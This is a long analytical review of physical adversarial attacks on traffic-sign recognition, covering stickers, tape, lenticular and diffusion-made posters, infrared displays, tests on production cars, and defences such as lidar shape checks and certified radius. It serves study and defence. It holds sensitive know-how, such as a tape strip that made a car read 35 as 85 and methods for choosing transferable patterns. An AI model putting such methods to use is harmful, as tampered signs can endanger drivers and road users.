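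Choosing the best examples made a large difference. A second classifier, which the team had not used to compute the patterns, gave the target label for only 7% of the 440 digital images. On the road videos, the same classifier gave the target label in 97% of frames for the more effective of the two altered signs.

### A sign with two faces

Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs by lenticular printing, in which a sheet of narrow lenses shows different images from different angles. One sign showed a speed limit of 60 from higher up and an overtaking ban from lower down, so a driver could see the limit while a camera mounted lower captured the ban. These two signs belong to different categories, as do the two shown by a second print, "turn left" and a speed limit of 60. A third print switched between "turn left" and "turn right", which are both mandatory signs.

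The recognition system correctly read each sign as it appeared from the angle of the photograph, with a confidence of 1.0. A better classifier would not have helped, because the camera captured a different image from the one the person saw.

This was an indoor demonstration with a phone 1.9 metres from the signs, and it would be hard to reproduce on a road. The team calculated that the driver's and the camera's lines of sight must differ by at least 12.5 degrees. If the driver's eyes and the camera were 30 centimetres apart, that would happen only within about 1.4 metres of the sign. From farther away, both would normally see the same image.

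### Other pairs of signs

Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay (2021), in *A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers*, provide some physical examples that start with signs other than stop signs. They designed 27 patches meant to need no special skill or precision, and photographed several, all targeted, on real signs.

One patch made an "ahead only" sign read as "no vehicles", a clear cross-category change from a mandatory sign to a prohibition, although both signs are round. Another made a 30 limit read as 120, a change within the speed-limit category. Two more made a priority road sign read as a different sign, one as "yield" and the other as "stop". These changes count as same-category here because all three signs belong to the group with unique designs, though their outlines differ.

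Lengyel and colleagues also put a random patch on the 30 limit and the "ahead only" sign, and it had no effect on either. This control suggests that the computed patches did more than cover part of the sign. But single photographs show only that a change is possible, not how often it would work.

### How much depends on the classifier

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became standard targets after the 2017 trials, so it matters whether they are typical. To test this, Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight networks on both American and German signs in their 2024 comparison. They included LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and a third network standard in attack research, CNN-STN, which can shift or rotate an image before classifying it. The other five were general-purpose image classifiers. All the attacks were targeted, and the researchers made a faint and a more visible version of each.

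On digital images of an American stop sign with faint marks, the three standard networks classified the sign as "speed limit 45" with confidences between 80% and 95%. Three of the general-purpose networks did the same, but with confidences of only 31% to 47%. The other two, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both versions of the attack. MobileNetV2 was more resistant than LISA-CNN without being less accurate on clean American signs, where both scored 99.71%.

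Pavlitska and colleagues then printed altered stop signs for the three standard networks, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the attack success rate across each video, in per cent. The target for the American versions was the 45 speed limit sign.

| Network | American data, faint marks | American data, visible marks | German data, faint marks | German data, visible marks |
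|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 39.1 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0 | 61.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CNN-STN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

LISA-CNN failed completely against faint marks when it was trained on American signs, but resisted them almost completely when the researchers trained it on German signs. They think this is because the American dataset is smaller. Whatever the reason, the network's design explains only part of its weakness.

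GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs, classified the sign as the target in less than 5% of the video, while Eykholt and colleagues got that result in 87.5% of frames with a network of the same design. The two tests differ in several ways, including that Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers from real photographs and had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. But the gap is large enough that the 2017 figures shouldn't be taken as typical of traffic sign classifiers. The general-purpose networks might do better still, although Pavlitska and colleagues tested those only on digital images.

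### Attacks that accept any wrong sign

Some recent attacks are untargeted, so their success rates combine misreadings within a sign category with misreadings across categories. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for plain black or white stickers that would cause a misreading when placed on the same part of any sign. They edited Street View images of three signs, "stop", "yield" and "merge", rather than altering physical signs, and tested the images only on LISA-CNN.

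Etim and Szefer tried six combinations of one or two stickers on each of three signs, a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. LISA-CNN misread 16 of the 18 images. Etim and Szefer don't sort these errors by category, but they list every wrong label. According to that list, all six altered stop signs and four of the yield signs were read as signs from another category, and all six merge signs were read as other warning signs.

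Fifteen of the 16 misreadings were the same label, "pedestrian crossing", so the apparently high rate of cross-category misreadings depended almost entirely on which signs were altered. Misreading a stop sign as a pedestrian crossing sign crosses categories, but misreading a merge sign that way does not, because merge and pedestrian crossing signs are both warnings. Etim and Szefer don't know why LISA-CNN favoured that label. With a single black sticker, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label generally rose as the sticker grew, which they put down to the sticker hiding more of the sign.

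In December 2025, Ji and colleagues published edge patches that alter only the area around a sign's outline and leave the symbol uncovered. Their method lowers the classifier's score for the true sign without favouring any particular replacement. They report success rates of up to 90% and also tested printed versions from several distances and angles.

The 90% success rate is untargeted, so it counts a 30 limit read as 40 the same as a stop sign read as a speed limit. These patches might push signs into other categories more often than marks on the symbol do, because the outline carries much of the information about a sign's category, but checking this would require a list of the wrong labels.

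### Making a sign out of a picture

An appearing attack does not have to overcome a real sign's shape and symbol. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents one called DiffSign. It uses a diffusion model, which produces a picture from a written description by gradually removing noise from a random image. DiffSign adjusts the model's inputs until a detector reports the chosen sign. It also uses a score to keep the picture close to a harmless description, such as a ghost or a robot, so that people see a logo or graffiti.

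The attack is targeted, and the researchers focused on two targets, a stop sign and a 5 km/h limit. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in different light. Overall, the detector reported the target sign in 83.3% of frames.

| Target | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
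| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers used a differently trained detector for each sign, so these figures don't show that a stop sign is harder to imitate than a speed limit sign. The 83.3% is also not a cross-category success rate, because a poster doesn't belong to any sign category to begin with.

In one version of the method, Ma and colleagues start from an image of a real speed limit sign and replace the number with something else, such as a robot. People no longer see an instruction, but the detector can still report a particular speed limit. Apparently, the detector can rely largely on a sign's general appearance, even when the symbol that distinguishes it from similar signs is gone.

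DiffSign also depended less on a particular model than SIB, an older appearing attack. In 1,000 simulated scenes, SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time against the detector used to create it, but at most 20.4% against any of seven others. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across the same eight detectors. The researchers made the stop sign poster using YOLO v5, and in outdoor tests its success ranged from 64% of frames with YOLO v4 to 100% with Faster R-CNN.

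## How reliably can one speed limit be made to read as another?

In the trials that made stop signs read as speed limits, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. With altered speed limit signs, researchers have fooled cars that people could buy. Their success rates run from about 40% to more than 90%, but one team counted drives, another counted signs and a third counted video frames, so the rates can't be compared directly.

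### Why researchers choose speed limits

All the speed limit signs in a country follow one template. German signs have a red rim, a white field and black digits, and only the digits change between 30 and 80. An American 35 and 85 differ only in the left-hand digit, and the right half of a 3 looks much like the right half of an 8. In a 32-by-32 pixel image, that digit might fill 8 by 14 pixels, so only about a tenth of the picture helps a classifier tell the two limits apart. This similarity is also why people and early programs so often mistook one unaltered speed limit sign for another.

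Some pairs of speed limits look more alike than others. An extra stroke can make a 3 resemble an 8, but no single stroke turns a 40 into a 60, so an attacker who wants a machine to read 40 as 60 has to use a computed pattern.

Speed limits also affect the car more directly than most signs do, because they give it a single number to act on. According to Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě*, a wrong limit carries over to the adaptive cruise control if the driver has it switched on.

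Teams testing real cars also chose speed limits because the cars made limited use of other signs. McAfee began with stop signs, and its stickers made a webcam-based classifier read one as an "added lane" warning. The team then switched to speed limits because cars at the time did not use stop signs to trigger braking or any other automated feature. The other two teams that tested real cars chose speed limits because their cars recognised no other signs. The shortage of cross-category results from those cars is therefore very weak evidence that such changes are harder to produce.

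Many newer cars read traffic signs. Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs* lists Mazda, Honda and Toyota among the makers whose systems read most kinds of sign, while General Motors mentions only speed limits.

### McAfee's 35 and 85

McAfee researchers altered a 35 mph speed limit sign so that two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, misread it. Both cars had a Mobileye camera built around the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers started with four adversarial stickers, but a single strip of tape on the 3 was enough to make the dashboard show 85.

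The Tesla's camera probably reported 85 because the strip of tape made the 3 in 35 look like an 8, which would make this a legible alteration. McAfee presents the result as a black-box attack that transferred from its own classifier. That may be true of the four stickers, but the classifier had misread the 35 as 45, not 85, and the tape also worked without any computed pattern around it.

The misreading changed the car's speed only if the driver double-tapped a lever, which set the cruise control to the limit that Tesla's Speed Assist feature had determined. In McAfee's video, the driver does this while the display shows 85, the car accelerates, and the driver brakes at about 50 mph.

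The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that McAfee tested a Model X 125 times over four days with various styles of sticker. In 43 of those runs the sign carried only the single strip, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them (58%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 72% if the runs were independent, and another car might give a different rate. McAfee told The Register that the misreading was not fully reliable while the car was moving, but once it happened the cruise control adopted the wrong speed every time.

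McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to change the cars already on the road. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent cameras handled such cases. McAfee tried a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, though it describes that testing as very limited.

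Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable EyeQ3 camera. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also sold cars with the EyeQ3, but he found no evidence that anyone had tried the altered sign on them.

### Would a person read 85 too?

Mobileye argued that the altered sign could fool a person too. It also told Gizmodo that it had designed the camera to support human drivers, and that driverless cars would use other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

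Gizmodo accepted the argument for the stickers that partly covered the digit, but doubted it for the tape, because many people had noticed nothing odd. It seems at least as likely that they missed the tape because it looked like part of the digit, in which case a person may well see an 8. According to Stumpf, McAfee wanted a change that would still let a person easily recognise the 35. Showing drivers the sign for a second or two and asking them for the number would be a simple way to settle whether they do.

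A driver who misread the 3 as an 8 might still doubt the sign. Limits of 85 mph are unusual, as The Register points out, and a road built for 35 rarely looks like one built for 85. If the Tesla made any comparable check, it didn't stop the car from accepting the number. So even if Mobileye is right that a person would misread the digit, the car made a mistake that most drivers wouldn't.

### Grey patterns on a test track

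Researchers at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, had already fooled a production car in 2019, using computed patterns instead of edited digits. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes how they adapted the patterns to speed limit signs. These signs show little except black digits on white, so even a small patch of colour stands out. The researchers therefore used only shades of grey, which they thought people might take for wear or sun damage. They judged this by eye because the usual mathematical measures of a change's size did not match how noticeable it looked.

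The attack was black-box, meaning the researchers could see only the car's final reading of each sign. They expected fewer than one in 20 of the patterns that fooled their own classifiers to fool the car too. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked would have been slow and expensive, so they filtered the patterns first.

They displayed each altered sign on a television and photographed it from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. They then gave the photographs to a classifier that they had not used to compute the pattern, and repeated the process with the clean sign. Each pattern got a score:

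$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{positions where the clean sign is read correctly and the altered sign is not}}{\text{positions where the clean sign is read correctly}}$$

Dividing by the second number prevents views in which the classifier couldn't read even a clean sign from raising the pattern's score. One pattern, photographed from 28 positions, scored 0.96.

The researchers put about 1,500 patterns through this test, and about 100 scored above 0.9. They narrowed these down to a few dozen, then picked a final set by hand and printed it at full size. No single setting of the method worked best for every sign.

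At a test track in the Negev desert, they put up altered and clean signs and drove a production car past them for several laps. They varied the speed from 30 to 70 km/h, the position in the lane and the time of day, and recorded the sign readings from the car's internal data network. The car reacted to an altered sign in one of four ways:

- it reported the true limit
- it reported the limit that the attackers had chosen
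- it reported nothing
- its recognition system froze for about a minute

The team had not expected the freezes and could not explain them. They counted a freeze or the chosen limit as a success and no response as a failure, reasoning that ignoring a tampered sign is sensible. By that count, about 40% of the printed signs worked, and they did so on almost every lap.

The 40% counts only signs that had survived heavy selection. If the team printed 36 signs, about 14 worked, or roughly 1% of the original 1,500 patterns, although some of the discarded patterns might have worked too. The 40% also includes signs that froze the system, so the share that changed one speed limit into another may be lower.

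Harman's results were, however, more repeatable than McAfee's. McAfee's strip of tape failed in 18 of 43 runs, while a Harman sign that worked once could be expected to work again on the next lap. An attacker who could test signs in advance on the same model of car would care more about this repeatability than about the 40%.

The list of reactions also includes no limits other than the true one and the chosen one. If the patterns had only made the digits hard to read, a sign meant to read as 30 would probably have been read as 50 or 80 some of the time. The car reported the chosen limit, which is decent evidence that a targeted attack can transfer to a commercial system. All of these wrong limits were misreadings within the same sign category, the only kind the team had aimed for.

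### From 40 to 60

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a complete detector, YOLO v5, on 50 classes of Chinese sign. They made altered signs to the official size and filmed them outdoors in more than 1,000 video clips, with over 100,000 frames. They compared four attacks, three of which started from a 40 km/h limit.

In a driving test, the researchers drove towards each sign at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day and analysed the frames from the last 30 metres. The table sorts the attacks by whether the true sign and the reported sign are in the same category.

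| Attack | True sign | Reading that counts as success | Category | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 40 limit | 60 limit | same | 92.9% of 645 frames |
| Untargeted | 40 limit | any other sign | same or different | 90.5% of 525 frames |
| Hiding | 40 limit | no sign | no reported sign | 96.5% of 824 frames |
| Appearing | none | 5 limit | no true sign | 60.5% of 630 frames |

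Only the targeted attack measures how often one speed limit is misread as another. The untargeted figure also includes misreadings outside the speed limit category. Labels in the sample frames include speed limits of 60 and 80, a catch-all class for other prohibitions, and a weight limit, which has the same red-rimmed circle as a speed limit.

The targeted attack worked best when the camera was 10 to 20 metres from the sign and no more than 45 degrees to one side. In daylight it weakened sharply beyond 20 metres, and at night it almost failed within 10 metres. When Jia and colleagues raised the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres, the success rate fell by 45 percentage points within 10 metres but rose from 54% to 96% between 20 and 25 metres.

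The 92.9% from the driving test looks high next to these figures. With the sign at 1.5 metres, the targeted attack succeeded in only 3% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Even if it had succeeded in every frame up to 20 metres, its average over the full 30 would be about 76%, assuming the frames were evenly spread. The driving-test figure may be higher because it counts only frames in which the detector could read the clean sign, which would leave out many of the distant ones. A car crosses the attack's best zone in 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h and in less than 0.4 seconds at 100 km/h. Whether that is long enough depends on how the car combines its frames.

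Making other models read a particular wrong limit was also much harder than making them give any wrong answer at all. Jia and colleagues tested the same signs on four detectors that they had not used to compute the patterns. The figures are percentages of frames filmed head-on from up to 30 metres.

| Detector | Targeted (40 read as 60) | Untargeted (40 read as anything else) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.6 | 99.8 |
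| SSD | 46.4 | 100 |
| RetinaNet | 2.0 | 52.2 |
| CenterNet | 0 | 47.8 |

Their explanation is that an untargeted pattern only has to suppress what makes the sign look like a 40, whereas a targeted one must also imitate a 60. They add that RetinaNet and CenterNet differ more from YOLO v5 in design than the other two detectors do.

The team also drove a 2021 production car past the hiding and untargeted signs. The car normally displays a limit after passing a sign, but it didn't display 40 after either one. A car that missed the sign would have behaved the same way, so the test doesn't show that the car read a different limit. Jia and colleagues don't give the number of runs or report testing the 60 pattern on the car.

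### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks matter mainly because they show how often machines misread a speed limit as something other than a speed limit, and less because they make 30 read as 80.

The clearest case is the infrared display that Kühr and colleagues placed in front of a German 30 limit sign. They tested four display sizes and two light patterns on two classifiers, from four distances between 5 and 20 metres, and reported the most common wrong label for each of the 64 combinations. The classifiers made errors in 61 combinations. The most common wrong label was "no vehicles", a red ring with nothing inside, in 40 of these and another speed limit in only four. In three of those four, the classifier misread fewer than 17% of the frames.

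The glowing disc may itself resemble a "no vehicles" sign, since a stop sign behind the same display also became "no vehicles" in most of the tests. Light washing out the digits and leaving what looks like an empty ring could explain the speed limit result, but not the stop sign result. In the researchers' simulations, "no vehicles" was among the most common wrong labels for the largest display. For the smaller displays, the simulated 30 most often became a 50, a same-category error that would be much more plausible to a driver, but in the physical tests these displays also mostly produced "no vehicles". Accidental errors usually leave a speed limit within its category, but it would be risky to assume the same of an untargeted attack like this one.

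The 2026 test of RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign also counted any wrong label as a success. The four test distances reported in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* were all under five metres. A car doing 35 mph covers five metres in about 0.3 seconds, so the test shows little about how a car would read the sign as it approached.

Ma and colleagues had more success with cars on sale, achieving a 97% overall success rate on systems from two leading brands. But they used an appearing attack, which makes a system detect a sign that isn't there, so it didn't change how the system read a real speed limit. A separate retest of published attacks on several production cars gives more direct evidence of how such systems respond to altered signs.

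Since 2024, the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the current limit using a camera, satellite positioning or both. It often shows the wrong limit even without an attack. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports a study in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three current models for more than 4,500 miles and checked the display each time the limit changed. The BMW i5 was right 90.3% of the time, the Tesla Model Y 82.6% and the MG ZS 74.3%.

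Many of these errors probably did not come from misread digits. The Tesla, for example, did poorly in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. The error rates are high enough that an attack test needs unaltered signs for comparison, as the Harman team had on its track. With error rates this high, a driver who sees a wrong limit on the dashboard also has little reason to suspect tampering.

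Combining the camera with a map could stop a car from accepting 85 on a road where the map gives 35. Hana Stolařová, who leads sign-reading development at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides which of the two the system gives more weight to. Most of the maps don't update online and go out of date, so a car that always followed the map would sometimes reject a correct reading of a new sign.

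## Is crossing categories harder than staying within one?

If an attacker accepts any wrong reading, the classifier will often mistake the sign for one that looks similar. Making it read a sign from another category requires changing the image a little more, but in experiments on ordinary image classifiers, such attacks have almost always succeeded. A car can make crossing categories much harder by checking the sign's outline with a second sensor, although this protects stop signs far better than speed limit signs.

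### The argument from outline

Stickers barely alter a sign's shape and usually leave most of its colour showing, so a stop sign with stickers on it is still octagonal and mostly red. An attacker can make a 30 look like an 80 by changing one digit, but can't make an octagon look round by marking its face. A classifier that uses the outline should therefore be harder to fool into choosing a label from another category than one from the same category.

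Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat this as a limit on the attacker. People must still see the original sign, so the attacker can't change the features they need to recognise it. For example, cutting a stop sign into a circle would destroy the sign.

Accidental errors fit this argument, since people and early programs mostly confused signs with the same outline. The infrared display that Kühr and colleagues put in front of a 30 limit sign fits too. When the sign was misread, the label was usually "no vehicles", which is in a different category but has the same outline and red ring. The argument is therefore about outlines, and it gives little reason to expect that round signs with different functions are hard to confuse.

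### What the classifier actually uses

The argument fails if the classifier makes little use of the sign's outline, and ordinary training doesn't require it to use the outline. A network learns whatever features separate the labels in its training images. If a patch of red and some white strokes are enough to pick out the stop signs, it can classify them without using their eight-sided shape. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite earlier findings that changes in texture easily mislead neural networks and that training them to rely on shape can make them harder to fool.

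In the 2017 trials, two classifiers read an octagonal stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) reports similar errors by the classifier LISA-CNN. Of nine altered images of a stop sign, LISA-CNN read six as speed limits, two as yield signs and one as "signal ahead", a warning sign. It misread seven of nine altered yield signs, at least five of them as speed limits.

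These results show that a sign's outline doesn't guarantee protection against misreading, but they can't show whether crossing categories is harder than staying within one. The stop sign is the only octagon on the list, so every misreading of it involves a change of outline. A fair comparison needs a sign that could be misread as another sign in its own category or as one from a different category.

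The wrong label may also depend more on the model than on the sign. LISA-CNN, for example, tends to mislabel signs as "pedestrian crossing". Etim and Szefer point out that an attacker who knows of such a tendency could take it into account when planning an attack.

Much of this counterevidence comes from LISA-CNN, a classifier that Pavlitska and colleagues found unusually easy to fool. Better classifiers may well rely more on a sign's outline. But a network that resists an attack meant to make a stop sign read as a speed limit of 45 might resist one meant to change a speed limit from 35 to 45 just as well, so Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether crossing categories is harder.

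### Evidence from everyday photographs

Several teams have measured the difference in difficulty directly, using photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. They sort a dataset's labels into broader groups and count how often an attack changes an image's predicted label to one in a different group. For road signs, the labels would be individual signs and the groups would be sign categories.

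*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from the one behind DiffSign, used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels in 20 groups. An untargeted attack made an ordinary network misread almost every image, but about a quarter of the images still got a label from the right group. Among the misread images, 37% stayed in their group, compared with about 5% if the wrong labels had been random.

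The attack made mistakes far more common, but 34% of the network's mistakes on unaltered photographs also stayed within the group, almost the same share as under the attack.

The team then ran a targeted attack that tried each label outside the true group until one worked. It succeeded on all 1,000 test images, so the ordinary network's tendency to stay within a group gave no protection against an attacker aiming for a label outside it.

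Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, found the same on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They also tested networks after adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with the correct labels. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of images that the network still placed in the right group.

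| Dataset | Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Attack designed to leave the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 87.5 | 26.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 76.5 | 43.1 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 81.7 | 12.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 64.2 | 26.1 | 21.5 |

With the ordinary networks, the attacker could bring the figure down to zero by aiming only at the most likely label outside the group, without searching for a suitable target.

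Untargeted attacks produced labels outside the image's original group more often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Kumano and colleagues attribute this to group size, since ImageNet groups had 1.79 labels on average, against five in CIFAR-100. An image in a small group has few wrong labels available within that group. Group size probably matters for road signs too, because a German speed limit sign can be misread as any of seven other speed limits, while a stop sign is the only octagonal sign.

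The follow-up paper *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much extra change a crossing takes. The researchers built a system in which one network picks one of eight broad groups, such as "bird" or "vehicle", and another picks the label within it. They attacked it with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that will alter an answer. Changing the label within a group meant altering the image by about 0.20% of its size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), while changing the group took 0.45%.

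Crossing groups therefore took a little over twice as much change. Both changes were tiny, though, and both attacks succeeded on every image.

### When the network has learned to resist

Adversarial training makes the outcome of an attack depend more on these groups. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10, whose ten labels divide into animals and vehicles. Untargeted attacks almost never made adversarially trained models label a vehicle as an animal, but still fairly easily made them mistake one animal for another.

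To look for a reason inside the networks, they also removed the non-linear steps, so that each label's score became a single weighted sum of the pixels, and compared the weights for each pair of labels. After adversarial training, the weights pointed in nearly the same direction for labels in the same group and in nearly opposite directions for labels in different groups. In such a network, a change that raises the "cat" score also tends to raise the "dog" score and lower the "truck" score. The pattern was much weaker after ordinary training.

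*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) found a more gradual effect with 1,010 species of animals and plants arranged in a family tree. Attacks aimed at closely related species reduced accuracy as much as unrestricted attacks did. Attacks aimed at distant branches succeeded less often, but the errors they caused were worse. Training the network on the broad branches first and the species later raised its accuracy under attack by 1.85 percentage points on average.

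Even so, an attacker who tries to cross groups has a good chance of succeeding. In tests by Kumano and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network put 76.5% of clean images in the right group, but only 26.1% after an attack designed to push them into a different one.

None of these five experiments used road signs. The effect probably runs in the same direction for signs, but there is little reason to expect the same numbers. The attacks could change every pixel by amounts too small to print, which nobody can do to a real sign. Sign categories also have standard outlines, which groups like "vehicle" lack, so a classifier that used outlines well might separate sign categories better than those groups.

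Having less control over the image could mainly limit an attacker's choice of target. Zimmer and colleagues argue that earlier infrared laser attacks could lower a classifier's confidence in the true sign but couldn't make it output a chosen label, because the attacker had too few things to adjust. A crude mark may similarly cause a misreading without letting the attacker choose its category.

A direct test would compute two patterns of equal size for the same 30 speed-limit sign, one meant to make classifiers read it as an 80 limit and the other as "keep right", and compare their success rates on the same classifiers. Adding a warning triangle as a third target would separate the effect of category from the effect of shape.

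### Checking the outline with lidar

A designer can require a system to use a sign's outline, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did with a two-stage classifier. The first stage identifies the sign's shape from lidar points. The second uses the camera image to identify the sign, but can choose only among signs of that shape.

To get matching data, the researchers took camera images and lidar scans that an instrumented car had recorded over five days in Karlsruhe. Cropping and labelling the signs by hand took about 40 hours and produced 3,138 images, each with its lidar points. The first classifier correctly identified the shape of 98.01% of its test signs.

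Lidar measures distance, so a flat mark on a sign's face barely changes the scan. The team confirmed this by scanning signs made of different materials. Even large stickers did not affect the recorded shape. The system still needs a camera to read what is printed on the sign.

For a stop sign, this defence is about as strong as one can be. Once the first classifier has identified an octagon, "stop" is the only possible label, whatever pattern is on the sign's face. The same is true of the yield sign. The car still has to detect the sign, so an attack that hides it from the car could get around the check.

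A shape check helps much less with speed limits. Of GTSRB's 43 classes, 15 are upright triangles, and the stop, yield and right-of-way signs each have a unique outline. The other 25 are round, including all the speed limits, prohibitions such as "no vehicles", and the blue mandatory signs. A shape check would therefore prevent a 30 limit from being read as a warning, but not as "no vehicles" or "keep right".

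The first classifier, at 98.01% accuracy, also misclassifies about 20 signs in every 1,000, and the second classifier then chooses from a list that doesn't contain the right answer. The best GTSRB classifiers misread about three clean images in 1,000. The two test sets differ, but a car that always followed the shape check might well make more mistakes on ordinary signs than one without it.

Lidar is also vulnerable to attack. In simulations against another shape classifier, Chandrasekaran and colleagues shifted the measured points and made the classifier output a triangle in 98% of attempts, a circle in 91% and a diamond in 32%. On a real sign, the depth would have to change by roughly one to three centimetres, which they think people could notice. They did not consider attacks that interfere with the laser scanner itself.

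### The certified radius

To measure what the shape check adds, the team used the certified radius, the size of image change below which a classifier's answer provably stays the same. They calculated it with randomised smoothing. The computer makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. One small change to the original can't shift many of those votes at once, which makes a guarantee possible:

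$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $R$ is the certified radius, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation, $\sigma$. The top label's share of the votes is $p_A$ and the runner-up's is $p_B$. The computer estimates both shares from a sample, so it uses a cautiously low figure for $p_A$ and a cautiously high one for $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes about 0.84 and 0.05 becomes about −1.64.

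Suppose, with invented figures, that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and that a classifier gives a round speed limit sign 0.80 of the votes. The runner-up is a stop sign with 0.12, and the next round sign has 0.05. Without a shape check,

$$R=0.25\times(0.84+1.18)\approx 0.50.$$

If lidar shows that the sign is round, the stop sign drops out and the other round sign becomes the runner-up:

$$R=0.25\times(0.84+1.64)\approx 0.62.$$

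The guarantee has grown by about a quarter. If the runner-up with 0.12 had been another speed limit, the shape check would not have removed it, and $R$ would have stayed at 0.50.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also renormalise, meaning they rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 again. If the last 0.03 of the votes in the example also went to round signs, rescaling the vote shares would raise $R$ to about 0.73. But dividing every share by the same number never changes which label wins, so it can't make the reading harder to alter, and 0.62 is the safer figure in this example.

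### How much the shape check gained

The team tested 3,000 images each of round and triangular signs at three noise levels. They report the average certified radius and the certified accuracy, which counts only images that the classifier reads correctly with a guaranteed answer.

| Signs | Noise σ | Radius without check | Radius with check | Certified accuracy without check | Certified accuracy with check |
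|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| Round | 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.642 | 56.54% | 58.39% |
| Round | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangular | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| Triangular | 0.5 | 1.641 | 1.659 | 50.67% | 58.94% |
| Triangular | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |

The average radius grew by at most about 3%. Certified accuracy improved more, especially for triangular signs, where it rose by 5 to 12 percentage points. More noise gives a larger radius but leaves fewer images that the classifier can read.

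The gains for round signs were small because, even without the shape check, the label closest to overtaking the true one was usually another round sign, which the check can't remove. This is also some of the best evidence that staying within an outline is easier.

The choice of groups matters a lot. When the same team sorted voice recordings by the speaker's gender before identifying the speaker, the average certified radius roughly doubled.

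Location can narrow the choice further. In a small trial, Chandrasekaran and colleagues combined the car's position with OpenStreetMap data to find places where a round sign could only be a speed limit. The certified radius increased again, by considerably more than with shape alone, and accuracy did not fall. This method blocks cross-category misreadings such as "no vehicles", but a 30 sign can still be misread as 80, so all the remaining misreadings are within the category.

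These guarantees also cover only changes much smaller than those a sticker makes. A mark that changes 200 of an image's pixel values by 0.6 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a size of $0.6\times\sqrt{200}$, or about 8.5, while the largest average radius in the table is 2.4. The team excluded stickers from the certificate, so the protection against them comes from lidar's inability to detect the pattern.

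### The weakest classifier sets the limit

An attacker who accepts any wrong reading needs to fool only one of the two stages, so the guarantee for the whole system is the smallest of the guarantees for its parts. For example, if both stages used the camera image, and the certified radius were 2.0 for the shape classifier and 0.5 for the round-sign classifier, the reading of a round sign would be certified only up to 0.5.

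Systems that use the same image at both stages have had mixed results. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried one on CIFAR-10, with living and non-living things as the groups. Accuracy under attack rose from 38.77% to 45.46%, although a published single-stage model trained with the same technique had reached 44.72%. On handwritten digits, where clustering produced the groups, accuracy under attack fell from 87.13% to 84.72%.

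Ma and colleagues built a similar system for CIFAR-100, with one network for the 20 groups and another for the labels within each group. After adversarial training, it kept 24.4% of images in the right group under the strongest attack, compared with 24.0% for a single network, a difference of four images in 1,000. It was less accurate on clean images, labeling 48.5% correctly, compared with 58.6% for the single network.

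In the version without adversarial training, attacking only the group network moved every image out of its group. That network used the same pixels the attacker was changing, a weakness that a lidar shape check avoids.

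## Which misreadings are the most dangerous?

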